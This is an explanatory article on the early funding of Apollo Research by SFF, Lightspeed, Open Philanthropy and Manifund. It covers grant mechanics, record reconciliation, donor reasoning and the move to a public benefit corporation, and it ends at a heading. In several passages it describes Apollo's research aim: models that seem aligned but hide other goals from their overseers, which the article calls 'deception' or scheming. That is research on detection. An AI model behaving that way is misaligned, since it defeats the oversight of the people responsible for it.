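# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's early funding of Apollo Research

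## The fund, the new organisation and how the fund decides

In 2023 Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor and co-creator of Skype, became one of the first large donors to Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception and was then only a few months old. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which ran the main grant round, listed about $880,000 from Tallinn to Apollo through three channels.

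The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" on its website. It collects applications, recruits outside evaluators and publishes recommended grants, which donors then decide whether to make. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, established it in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit he had co-founded, whose money came from Tallinn. Tallinn has remained the main donor. His published priorities guide the evaluators, but they are free to back other projects and sometimes do. SFF's first round, at the end of 2019, distributed $2.01 million, and the two rounds of 2023 came to $21 million and $21.29 million, according to the running list in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

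"SFF funded Apollo" is shorthand for a process in which advisers put a value on the application, some of the money could go out early on one adviser's recommendation, and Tallinn made the final decision.

### The S-Process

SFF's second round of 2023, which covered Apollo, had six advisers, called Recommenders. The two donors were Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The round used SFF's standard method, the S-Process (the S stands for "simulation"). Before anybody commits money, its software calculates which grants would follow if the donors relied slightly more on one adviser and slightly less on another.

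A Recommender starts by drawing a curve for each applicant that shows how much good the next dollar would do, given the dollars the applicant already has. SFF calls this curve a marginal value function. The Recommender draws a curve instead of giving a single score because an organisation's first $100,000 may pay for a lead researcher and its tenth $100,000 for something it could do without.

The software then allocates the Recommenders' money in turns. On each turn, a Recommender's next slice of money goes to the applicant with the highest value on that Recommender's own curves, given how much each applicant has already received from everybody. If applicant *j* has received *x<sub>j</sub>*, Recommender *i*'s next slice goes to the *j* with the largest *v<sub>ij</sub>*(*x<sub>j</sub>*).

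After the simulation's first run, the Recommenders meet. They choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each can vote for as many topics as they like. They then debate, revise their curves and rerun the simulation. Their inputs become final when the last meeting ends. The donors also draw curves, which show how much they value each additional dollar a given Recommender directs. In the 2023 round, the donors could adjust the final amounts by hand as well.

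To illustrate the effect of turn-taking, suppose a donor has $400,000 to give in steps of $100,000 and splits it evenly between two Recommenders, Ana and Ben. Three organisations have applied. The numbers are the value each Recommender puts on an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9, 7, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Birch | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 7, 3 |
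| Cedar | 6, 5, 2 | 6, 5, 2 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to Alder (9). Ben gives $100,000 to Birch (8). On her second turn, Ana compares another step for Alder (7) with a first step for Cedar (6) and chooses Alder again. Ben also chooses Birch again over Cedar. The money has now run out, and Cedar, the only applicant they both like, gets nothing.

A committee that averaged the two columns would instead have given $200,000 to Cedar and $100,000 each to Alder and Birch. Even either Recommender alone, with the whole $400,000, would have given Cedar half of it. Cedar loses because each Recommender has only two turns and uses both on a favourite. If the pot were $200,000 larger, Cedar would get all of the extra money.

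SFF deliberately designed the system to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, and it warns readers not to take the results as the group's average opinion. By 2025 it had partly changed course. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated adviser that spends according to the average of everybody's curves. In that round, FAR AI, a safety research non-profit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 recommendation from the simulated adviser and only $243,000 from the twelve human ones, which is about what one would expect for a real project like Cedar.

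A recommendation from the 2023 round is therefore decent evidence that at least one of the six recommenders thought highly of the applicant, but weak evidence of what the other five thought. Recommenders could publicly disown a grant they thought was a mistake, which SFF marks with an asterisk, but none did in that round.

A known weakness of the method is that a Recommender who expects a colleague to fund a good project can rank it low and save turns for something else. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, discussed this problem in Chen's *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026). His remedy is that the donor acts last, after seeing the Recommenders' reasoning, and can shift money away from anyone who seems to be gaming the system, or pull out. By then, Habryka had become a critic of how SFF runs the process. He particularly objected that SFF wanted every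 Recommender to read every application, when people could specialise in fields they know.

Donors can also ignore the result. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that, in the same round as Apollo's grant, the S-Process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tallinn had already decided on his own to give the group $1 million.

### Faster money and other channels

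A round takes months, which is a problem for an organisation that needs to make job offers now, so SFF also offers speculation grants. It gives individuals called Speculators a budget of Tallinn's money, from which each can approve grants before a round ends. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was one of them. He wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (Aaronson, 2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to direct to charities as he saw fit.

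The advance counts toward the amount the round later recommends. If an applicant has received *Y* early and the round recommends a total of *Z*, the applicant gets a further max(0, *Z* − *Y*). For example, an applicant that has received $300,000 gets another $200,000 if the round recommends $500,000. If the round recommends only $100,000, the applicant gets nothing more but keeps the $300,000.

Speculators have a reason to care what the later panel will think, because its verdict affects their budgets. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, the fund's guide to the scheme as of February 2025, gives an example. Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves a grant of $50,000, leaving her $150,000. The next round's Recommenders judge that grant, and depending on their verdict and on how much Tallinn sets aside for such settlements, her budget might rise by $99,000, to $249,000. A grant they thought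 poor would add less to her budget. She never receives any money herself, only more or less influence over how Tallinn's is spent. A speculation grant still starts with one person's judgement, and the money is not taken back if the panel is lukewarm about it.

The *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023), which covered the round that included Apollo, set a deadline of 27 June, or 20 June for applicants who also wanted expedited funding. Expedited funding could arrive within a week of the request, though SFF expected to pay most of it by 29 August. Requesting it was optional in that round, but the next year's *Application Announcement* (2024) made a request a condition of entry.

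The same 2023 announcement opened SFF to for-profit companies for the first time. They could apply for non-dilutive grants, in which the donor takes no shares in return, if the money served a philanthropic purpose. SFF expected most or all of these grants to come from Tallinn through Survival and Flourishing .Com (SFC), a related entity since renamed Survival and Flourishing Corp. SFF's own account is a donor-advised fund, which is held at a public charity and from which a donor recommends gifts. SFC provided a way to fund recipients that were not charities.

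Lightspeed Grants was a separate but related programme. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong, opened it in June 2023 with Tallinn as its largest funder. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) complained that existing grantmakers took months to reply and that donors often waited to see whether somebody else would pay first. He promised most applicants an answer within 60 days and offered a two-week option that drew on the budgets of SFF's Speculators.

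Its algorithm was a variation on SFF's. Each evaluator first spent a budget as if nobody else were taking part. When several evaluators chose the same organisation, they shared the cost. If four each gave it $1,000, it received $1,000 in total and each evaluator got $750 back to spend on their next choice. The software repeated this until the refunds were almost zero.

Lightspeed set its grant amounts first, and SFF took them into account in its own round to avoid funding the same need twice. SFF also published Lightspeed's grants alongside its own, so $9.62 million of the $21.29 million announced for that round came from Lightspeed. According to Habryka, no Lightspeed evaluator sat on SFF's previous panel or its next one. An applicant funded by both had therefore convinced two separate groups of evaluators, although the money came largely from one man.

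### Apollo at its launch

Apollo was very new when it applied to SFF. *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, Beren Millidge and colleagues, 2023) introduced it on LessWrong on 30 May 2023, four weeks before SFF's deadline. Apollo's director, Marius Hobbhahn, had grown up in Nuremberg and was 27 when Prospect profiled him that autumn in a shared office in Whitechapel. He explained that Apollo was named after the Greek god of truth and light, not the Moon missions.

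The founders counted eight people in the starting team: Hobbhahn; Lee Sharkey, who led research and strategy; Chris Akin, the chief operating officer; Dan Braun, the lead engineer; the research scientists Lucius Bushnaq and Mikita Balesni; Jérémy Scheurer, who was to join some months later; and Millidge. The Apollo Research launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Millidge as having already left, on good terms, for something else.

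The founders worried most about a model that seems aligned with its developers' aims but has other aims and hides them from the people overseeing it. Apollo mostly called this "deception" in its early texts; "scheming" became the usual term later. The founders thought it was a crucial step in many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. They also thought that detecting it would warn developers, give lawmakers a concrete failure to examine, and let researchers check whether their fixes worked.

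They proposed to look for deception in two ways. One was behavioural evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model does. Testing directly for full-blown deception is hard and perhaps risky, so they planned to break it into parts and test, for instance, whether a model has goals, can reason about means to an end, and understands its own situation. In the comments under the post, Hobbhahn said they would first test for these parts while giving the model a lot of help, then test for deception more generally, and then remove the help step by step to see whether the behaviour persisted. After that, they would study which training methods make a model more deceptive.

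The team's other line of research was interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The team was trying to get round superposition, the tendency of a neural network to store several unrelated concepts in overlapping patterns, so that no single part has one clear meaning. Early experiments looked promising, but the team acknowledged that it did not know whether the techniques would work on larger models, and it meant to "fail fast" if they did not. It wanted to pursue both lines because it expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural test, and auditors would then have to examine the models' internal workings.

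Apollo also wanted to use its tests to audit the leading AI companies' models as an outside organisation, and to advise governments on rules for such audits. More broadly, it hoped to move the burden of proof onto developers, as in medicine or aviation. The founders promised that if their tools weren't good enough for dangerous models, they would make that widely known and argue against building or releasing such models. They did not expect auditing alone to make advanced AI safe. They wrote that, at best, it would turn a problem that humanity has one chance to solve into one that allows several attempts.

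One reader asked what happens after an evaluation finds a dangerous capability, and Sharkey agreed that the question was neglected. Another, Jordan Taylor, doubted that a test for deception could be convincing enough to make people act and still leave them time to do so. Both points bear on what funding for Apollo could achieve, because a test protects people only if someone acts on its results.

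Another question was whether a new group was needed, since ARC Evals (later METR) was already testing models for a wide range of dangerous abilities, including copying themselves and acquiring resources. Apollo's founders described their approach as narrow and deep by comparison. They also argued that a second team would be worth having even if it did nothing distinctive, because separate teams are less likely to make the same mistakes. That seems right, though it supports having a second team rather than choosing Apollo in particular.

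Apollo was at first formally part of Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit that acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering money for a project with no charitable status of its own. Apollo Research (2023) told prospective donors that this arrangement gave it 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities. The founders planned to leave Rethink Priorities within six to twelve months and had not decided whether to become a non-profit or a company with a public purpose. This was no great obstacle for a donor like Tallinn, who could fund charities through SFF's account and anything else through SFC.

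## The published grant records

SFF publishes its grants in an announcement for each round and in a cumulative list that gives a figure for every recommendation since 2019. The two figures for Apollo's 2023 award differ by $239,500.

### The 2023 award

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement for the second half of 2023 lists $490,000 for Apollo through SFF, $115,331 through SFC and $277,169 through Lightspeed, for a total of $882,500. SFF had already advanced the entire $490,000 as a speculation grant. Lightspeed split its award into a first tranche of $239,500 and a second of $37,669. Apollo was the only recipient in the round to get money from all three channels.

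The same award appears as $643,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's cumulative list. SFF does not explain the difference, but the numbers fit if the list includes Lightspeed's second tranche but not its first.

| Part of the 2023 award | Amount | In the cumulative list? |
|---|---|---|
| SFF speculation grant | $490,000 | Yes |
| SFC grant | $115,331 | Yes |
| Lightspeed, second tranche | $37,669 | Yes |
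| *Subtotal* | *$643,000* | |
| Lightspeed, first tranche | $239,500 | No |
| **Total from Tallinn** | **$882,500** | |

This is a reconstruction, but the same rule works for other recipients. Lightspeed awarded $231,500 to the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) in Prague, including $185,500 in the first tranche. The remaining $46,000, plus $12,000 through SFF, makes $58,000, the figure in the cumulative list. The list rounds sums down to the nearest thousand. For example, FAR AI's grants add up to $464,977 by this rule, and the list shows $464,000.

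The cumulative list therefore omits 27% of Tallinn's 2023 award to Apollo. Adding the whole Lightspeed grant to the list's figure gives $920,169, which is too high because it counts $37,669 twice.

The $643,000 is probably also the total that SFF's panel settled on. SFF set its own grants after Lightspeed's, aiming to bring each applicant to a chosen total. Neither Lightspeed's second tranche nor the SFC grant is a round number, but they add up to exactly $153,000, the difference between $643,000 and the $490,000 advance. So SFF seems to have calculated the SFC grant by subtracting the advance and Lightspeed's second tranche from $643,000. The grants to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the only other recipient of SFC money in the round, follow the same pattern, with $22,125 from Lightspeed and $397,875 from SFC adding up to $420,000. Perhaps the Recommenders treated Lightspeed's first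 tranche as money Apollo already had, though SFF doesn't say so.

If this is right, the panel thought the advance to Apollo was, if anything, too small. By contrast, seven of the twelve speculation grants in the announcement were larger than the amount the round later recommended from Tallinn. SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, had an advance of $885,000, but the later recommendations came to about $346,000. Apollo's advance was the largest that the round fully endorsed. SFF does not name the Speculator or Speculators who approved it.

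Apollo's $882,500 was the fourth-largest sum from Tallinn in the round, behind those for Tegmark's group, the Center for AI Safety and SERI MATS. It was about 4% of the $21.29 million total.

SFF lists the receiving charity for Apollo's grant as "N/A", although Rethink Priorities was Apollo's fiscal sponsor at the time. The other two recipients with "N/A" are the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Amodo Design, an engineering company. "N/A" would make sense for the SFC part of Apollo's award, but less for the $490,000 through SFF's donor-advised fund. SFF may have had only one field for a grant paid through several routes, but the announcement doesn't specify which legal entity received each part.

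SFF describes speculation grants as money it has already distributed, so the $490,000 was fairly certainly paid. For the other $392,500, the announcement shows only what SFF and Lightspeed intended to grant, not what they paid. Most such grants probably go through, but SFF has warned in other rounds that some might not happen if the donor finds the logistics too difficult.

### The comparison with ARC Evals

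One of those warnings comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), which covers the first half of the year. Apollo is not listed, which is unsurprising because it launched at the end of May. SFF recommended that Tallinn give $3,247,000 to ARC Evals, then part of the Alignment Research Center and now METR. This was the largest single recommendation of the round and 3.7 times Apollo's total from all three channels later that year.

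A grant's size depends partly on how much money the applicant can use and what it already has, so the gap doesn't show that Tallinn or his advisers thought ARC Evals was 3.7 times as good. ARC Evals was an established team, whereas Apollo had no published results. Applicants also face different competition in different rounds.

The comparison makes it hard to argue that Tallinn was singling out Apollo. He was funding AI evaluations more generally, and most of the money went to ARC Evals, the older group. Apollo's award was unusual in that more than half of it was an advance from a speculation grant. ARC Evals had no speculation grant, and its whole recommendation came from the panel.

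### Later rounds

In the next round, Tallinn's support for Apollo fell by more than two-thirds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $251,000, this time with Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity. SFF had divided its twelve Recommenders into a Main Track of six and two specialised tracks of three, one concerned with freedom and the other with fairness. The Main Track accounted for $224,000 of Apollo's money. Another $26,000 came from the simulated Synthetic Mean Recommender, and the specialised tracks contributed nothing. (The missing $1,000 is due to rounding.)

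The total included a speculation grant of only $10,000. By then, applicants needed a speculation grant to be sure of consideration in the round, and about twenty other organisations had one of the same size. The grant is better understood as a way to secure consideration than as an early bet like the one in 2023.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) simulates how the 2024 panel would have allocated more money. The entry that appears to be Apollo's, for a project under Rethink Priorities, is $0 with an extra $5 million and $110,000 with an extra $10 million. SFF left out small amounts, so the zero may stand for a small grant, but Apollo still seems not to have been one of the panel's top priorities for additional money. METR's entry is similar, at $0 and $120,000, while the mentorship programme MATS would have received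 $220,000 from the extra $5 million.

Apollo has no entry for 2025. SFF does not publish a list of unsuccessful applicants, so it is unclear whether Apollo applied that year.

Apollo appears in the records again in 2026 as Apollo Research PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, for "general support of AI scheming and governance work". Most charities in the same round are listed with only "general support", while several other companies have a description like Apollo's. Naming the work is one way to hold a company to the philanthropic purpose that SFF requires.

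Many recipients in that round are listed with a small sum from Tallinn and a large one from Moskovitz, so the $9,000 does not necessarily mean that Tallinn had lost interest in Apollo. Dovetail, for instance, has $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz. SFF does not explain how the two donors divided the grants, and its page inviting applications names only Tallinn as a funder. According to the same page, SFF would announce recommendations throughout the autumn of 2026, so the list may not be final.

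Tallinn's recorded awards to Apollo total $1,142,500, 77% of which dates from 2023. From 2024 to 2026, SFF recommended more for METR than for Apollo. It recommended $204,000 for METR in 2024, slightly less than for Apollo, then $120,000 in 2025 and $775,000 in 2026. Tallinn also pledged METR up to $1,854,000 across the 2025 and 2026 rounds if it raised money elsewhere. Apollo has no matching pledge.

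### The other early money

The oldest grants in Apollo's history were made before Apollo was founded. The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants to people working on AI safety and other risks to humanity's future. Its payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $30,103 for Hobbhahn's AI safety research, with a decision date of February 2022. *Marius Hobbhahn*, published by the same grantmaking team under the name AI Risk Mitigation Fund, describes this as a nine-month stipend for research alongside a PhD in Tübingen and gives July 2022 as the award date. The fund may have decided on the grant in February and awarded it in July.

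In May 2022, the fund awarded Hobbhahn another $50,000 to try out a programme that would approach promising people and encourage them to move into AI safety. It also supported two other members of Apollo's starting team. Bushnaq shared grants of $125,000 and $72,560 for work on the structure of neural networks, and Scheurer shared $4,300 to take part in an interpretability programme. These grants helped several of Apollo's founders work in the field before Apollo existed.

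Some of the stipend money may have come from Tallinn. In its two 2021 rounds, SFF had recommended that he give $2,092,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund. According to Bergal and colleagues, about 45% of the fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker backed by Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving. The fund pools its donations, so nobody can trace an individual stipend to a particular donor, but Apollo's two biggest early backers were both contributing to it.

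Open Philanthropy was also the largest funder of Apollo itself. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a recommendation of $1,535,480 in June 2023 for start-up costs. Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant of $2,178,700 in 2024 for general support. Its pages, like SFF's, say only that the grants were "recommended", so they don't confirm that the money was paid.

Manifund provides better evidence on this point. The website gives individuals, called regrantors, budgets to award to projects of their choice. In the summer of 2023, Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* announced $310,000 for Apollo, its largest grant up to then. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put in $100,000, and Tristan Hume, also at Anthropic, put in $200,000. Manifund's ledger of Apollo's account lists both donations and withdrawals. Apollo withdrew $310,249 and then $15,160 in 2023,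 and later $4,000 and $10,000, for a total of $339,409.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of $335,000, from Hume, Hubinger and a third regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch. This is probably the regrantors' share, since the ledger's total is $334,999 without three gifts of $250, $160 and $4,000 that look like ordinary donations. Manifund dates all of the $335,000 to between August and December 2023, but according to the ledger the last $10,000 arrived about a year later.

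| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose | Share of disclosed 2023 money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | February 2022 | $30,103 | Stipend for Hobbhahn | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund | May 2022 | $50,000 | Hobbhahn's recruitment pilot | – |
| Open Philanthropy | June 2023 | $1,535,480 | Start-up costs | 56% |
| Jaan Tallinn (SFF, SFC and Lightspeed) | 2023 | $882,500 | General support | 32% |
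| Manifund donors | 2023 | $325,409 | Hiring researchers | 12% |
| Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $2,178,700 | General support | – |
| Jaan Tallinn (SFF) | 2024 | $251,000 | General support | – |
| Manifund donors | After 2023 | $14,000 | Hiring researchers | – |

The disclosed awards for 2023 total $2,743,389, and Tallinn's share is just under a third. Adding the 2024 grants and the rest of the Manifund money lowers Tallinn's share to 22% and raises Open Philanthropy's to 72%.

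Manifund recalls that its regrantors came in after about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Open Philanthropy's start-up grant and SFF's speculation grant add up to $2,025,480, so the rest of Tallinn's 2023 money had probably not arrived by then. At that point, he had supplied 24% of the two funders' combined total. The records don't show which funder committed first, because SFF gives no date for the speculation grant.

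Apollo told prospective supporters on Manifund in 2023 that it could not publish a detailed list of its funders, but it put the smaller ones at under $200,000 in total. Another $200,000 would lower Tallinn's share of the 2023 money to 30%, so undisclosed gifts would make little difference to his share unless larger ones came later in the year.

SFF published no reasons for any of its grants to Apollo. It lets Recommenders release their own curves and notes but does not release them itself. Open Philanthropy's page on the start-up grant briefly describes Apollo's plans but gives no argument for funding them. Manifund's regrantors did post their reasons and doubts, beneath Apollo's application.

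## What the funders and Apollo said

Apollo answered many of the Manifund donors' doubts in the comments on its application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*. None of the donors wrote on behalf of SFF, but they were judging the same organisation in the same months and discussed SFF's money while its round was still open.

### Apollo's finances in mid-2023

Apollo Research launched with some initial funding and estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. It said it could make good use of at most $4–6 million on top of its existing funds. Within a week, it raised that figure to $7–10 million because its hiring plans had changed.

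Manifund co-founder Austin Chen asked on the site how much Apollo had raised so far. Apollo checked with its biggest funders and disclosed about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 in SFF speculation grants and less than $200,000 from everybody else. It expected the money to fund its existing team of six technical staff and a chief operating officer for about a year. Apollo wrote that it had "received" the SFF money, which is better evidence of payment than SFF's own list.

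Apollo estimated that one more researcher or engineer would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including a London salary, benefits, visa sponsorship and computing. At that rate, SFF's $490,000 advance covered between 2.0 and 3.3 person-years of technical work. The estimate applies to adding someone to an organisation that already has an office and managers. Dividing the roughly $2.2 million Apollo had raised by its seven staff gives a cost of over $300,000 a head, at which the advance covered about one and a half person-years.

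The advance was also 22–24% of the funding Apollo had disclosed, depending on how much the small donors gave. If that funding covered a year of Apollo's costs, SFF's share covered a little under three months.

### Why the donors gave

Evan Hubinger wrote that an ideal agenda for a new alignment organisation would look much like Apollo's. He was excited about tests for deception and interpretability, and especially about combining them. He thought both Hobbhahn and Sharkey were competent enough to give the plan a real attempt. He declared a conflict of interest because he had mentored Hobbhahn in the SERI MATS programme.

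Tristan Hume cited earlier research by Apollo founders Hobbhahn and Sharkey, which he said had contributed significantly to Anthropic's work on dictionary learning, a technique for breaking a neural network's activity into parts that people can understand. He also thought that outsiders could do useful work in Apollo's fields without much computing power, and that a London office could hire good people who would struggle to get an American visa.

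Marcus Abramovitch made the boldest predictions. He thought Apollo could become a European centre for AI safety and might be able to spend more than $20 million a year within four years. He was also willing to bet that, after 18 months to two years, it would have done more per dollar than most grants, though he admitted this would be very hard to measure.

These are mostly judgements about the founders and their plan, since Apollo had no published results. Hubinger and Hume were well qualified to make them, but Hubinger was assessing his own former student. They also set the amount fairly roughly, agreeing that a combined $300,000 was reasonable for starting operations. Hume paid the larger part because he preferred Apollo to his other options by a wider margin than Hubinger did.

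### Their doubts and Apollo's replies

Several commenters worried that Apollo would grow too fast. Hubinger wanted it to be well funded but was wary of the money going straight into hiring, and Chen doubted that it could find and manage enough good people. Apollo replied that it was short of people to run experiments, not of ideas, and that several of its staff had managed others before. It also argued that growing too slowly would be harder to correct, because recruiting anybody would take about three months, whereas if it grew too quickly it could skip the next hiring round. This is a good argument for one cautious round of hiring but a weaker one for a larger expansion, because Apollo would still have to pay the people it had already hired.

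Hubinger's other reservation was that a small lab might not get access to the most advanced models, which would make its work much slower. He was particularly concerned that Apollo would draw in people who could otherwise do safety research inside a large AI company, where access is easier. Apollo did not respond to this in the Manifund discussion. In its launch post, it had argued that its research could be useful to academics and AI companies even if it never audited a leading model. Apollo was raising money to achieve much more than that, and it did eventually get access.

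Abramovitch thought Apollo was expensive per person compared with Manifund's other projects. Apollo said that independent researchers usually leave costs such as computing, pensions, insurance and office space out of their applications. It budgeted about $200,000 per person in total, which was less than the starting salary alone for many technical jobs at safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. Apollo estimated that its salaries were between a half and a tenth of those at the leading AI companies. The comparison with other employers seems more relevant than the one with individual grants, because Apollo was competing with those employers to hire experienced engineers.

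Abramovitch also asked why SFF and Open Philanthropy didn't pay for everything. He guessed that they were afraid of creating another organisation that would speed up AI development, or were saving their money for other things. Apollo could not speak for its funders, but it responded to the first guess by saying that it trained no models, so becoming an AI developer would take a lot of effort, and that it had a policy of withholding results that might be dangerous.

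He also worried that Apollo would naturally try to raise as much as it could, while nobody was working out how much it should get. Apollo answered that its spending target was "not infinite" but that it had obvious uses for more money now. It estimated that it could productively spend $5–7 million in its first year and $10–20 million in its second. For comparison, it noted that Redwood Research, another AI safety lab, had started with $10 million and received another $10 million a year later.

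### What would have happened without SFF

Apollo would probably have survived without SFF's advance. Open Philanthropy had supplied three times as much, and the remaining money would have kept the existing team going for about nine months, during which Apollo could have looked for more funding. Losing the advance would more likely have hurt hiring. Apollo said that a runway of more than ten months made planning easier and helped it recruit experienced people, who are often reluctant to join an organisation that may soon run out of money.

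The $1.4 million funding gap in the launch post could make SFF's contribution look even smaller. If Apollo calculated the gap before counting Open Philanthropy's grant, that grant exceeded it by about $135,000, and SFF's advance would have gone entirely toward growth or a longer runway. If Apollo had already counted the grant, SFF covered about a third of the gap. Apollo didn't say whether it had, but Open Philanthropy dates its award to June, after the launch post, and Apollo described its funds at launch only as enough to get off the ground. These details slightly favour the first reading.

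Other donors might have replaced the money, since a popular applicant usually has other sources of funding. Chen had heard "almost universal praise" for Apollo and thought Manifund was bound to fund it, with only the amount uncertain.

Apollo gave Chen a reason to doubt that popularity was enough. It said several funders had assumed that someone else had already filled the whole funding gap, or had wanted to give less because they expected others to give more. Chen had just given an example himself when, playing devil's advocate, he suggested that Manifund might hold back because Lightspeed and SFF would probably pay.

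If donors are all waiting for each other, the first one to commit money does more good than the size of the grant suggests. But the same habit means that a large grant from SFF gives the next donor an excuse to give less, in which case some of Tallinn's money replaced other people's. Apollo's remark supports both possibilities. Apollo was also asking for money, so it had a strong reason to tell donors not to count on others. Manifund's regrantors did give after learning about the SFF grant, so it did not deter them entirely.

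SFF's advance most plausibly let Apollo hire two or three people some months earlier than it otherwise could have. The effect was larger only if Open Philanthropy or the regrantors gave because SFF had, and nobody involved has said so. Apollo's later comments on Manifund add little evidence about this. Apollo thanked the donors, linked to a review of its first year, and, when it closed the project, explained that it had forgotten about it "for a long time".

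### From charity to company

Donors in 2023 knew that Apollo might become a company. In its launch post, Apollo said the choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and on whether it could find a product that both sold and made AI safer. It wrote that philanthropic or public sources would ideally fund it completely, and that trying to maximise profits from auditing would create "obvious perverse incentives".

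By the time of the Manifund application, the possibility had become a plan for Apollo to turn into a public benefit corporation within a year. Apollo thought this would help it grow faster and draw on more kinds of funding. Abramovitch disliked the idea and wanted Apollo to be a non-profit instead of a company selling audits. He thought donations in the first few years would be pivotal. Apollo replied to his other reservations but not to the one about its corporate form.

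Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a change that took two and a half years. It said it was making the change because demand was growing and a non-profit would struggle to meet it at the necessary scale. It did not mention any shortage of donations, and it expected philanthropy to keep funding part of its governance work and research.

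The venture capital firm 50Y led the company's seed round, its first sale of shares to outside investors. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to take, but it did not publish the amount. The money was for a new product business, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents.

A change like this raises a problem for the earlier donors, who had paid for research that private shareholders would now profit from. Apollo's answer was to have an outside firm value the intellectual property the company wanted, and then to buy it from the non-profit at that value. Apollo intends the non-profit's remaining funds to support its original mission, for example by building the field of evaluations.

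This safeguard is sensible, but outsiders can't check it because Apollo didn't name the price or the valuer. It also covers only part of what donations had paid for. By 2026 Apollo's most valuable assets may well have been its experienced staff and its working relationships with AI companies, which are hard to sell as intellectual property.

Apollo also reserved two seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, and the second mission director will join only when it grows to six. Kokotajlo can object to decisions, but the other two directors can outvote him unless he has a veto, and Apollo did not announce one. It said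 it was still working on further safeguards.

Apollo's work now differs somewhat from what the 2023 donors paid for. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes scheming research, monitoring and governance. Within the scheming research, evaluations now rank second to studying how scheming arises in training, because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Interpretability, half of the agenda that had excited Hubinger and Hume, has no section of its own in the update. Some of this change is ordinary learning, since Apollo had promised in 2023 to drop techniques that failed. The monitoring product, Watcher, is more a result of the new structure.

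### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Apollo's early donors had close ties to Anthropic, whose models Apollo would later test. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large investment round, of $124 million, and that Moskovitz had taken part. It also listed Tallinn among the investors in its next round. Most of the money Open Philanthropy was spending came from Moskovitz, and Hubinger and Hume worked at Anthropic. Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Hubinger and Hume together supplied about 92% of Apollo's known funding for 2023, if the smaller donors gave the full $200,000. In his declaration of conflicts on Manifund, Hubinger mentioned mentoring Hobbhahn but not working at Anthropic.

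The stakes have since become far more valuable. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, put its value at about $1.1 trillion. The Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, in *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026), estimated Tallinn's total assets, including his Anthropic shares, at €15.5 billion.

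There is no sign that Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, asked for an evaluator that would go easy on Anthropic or be hard on its competitors. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, he told the BBC in December 2026 that AI training should halt, and he approved of the US government's decision to stop the release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. A halt to training could cost him a great deal of money. His statements in 2026 don't prove what he was thinking in 2023, but they make it hard to believe that he funds evaluators to protect his shares.

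A subtler concern is that donors choose organisations that already think as they do, and so don't need to put pressure on anybody. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that many of the groups monitoring Anthropic employ people who share a worldview with its staff. The Manifund comments show how this can happen innocently. Two Anthropic researchers backed a former student and a colleague in the field whose work their company was using, and they gave good reasons.

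Donors' wealth also affects how much scrutiny AI gets. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fell, the money for auditing AI would shrink when audits were most needed. The article is about Redwood Research and METR. Its argument applies less well to Apollo's first year because Open Philanthropy's money came overwhelmingly from Facebook, although Facebook's parent, Meta, also develops AI.

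### Payment by the companies tested

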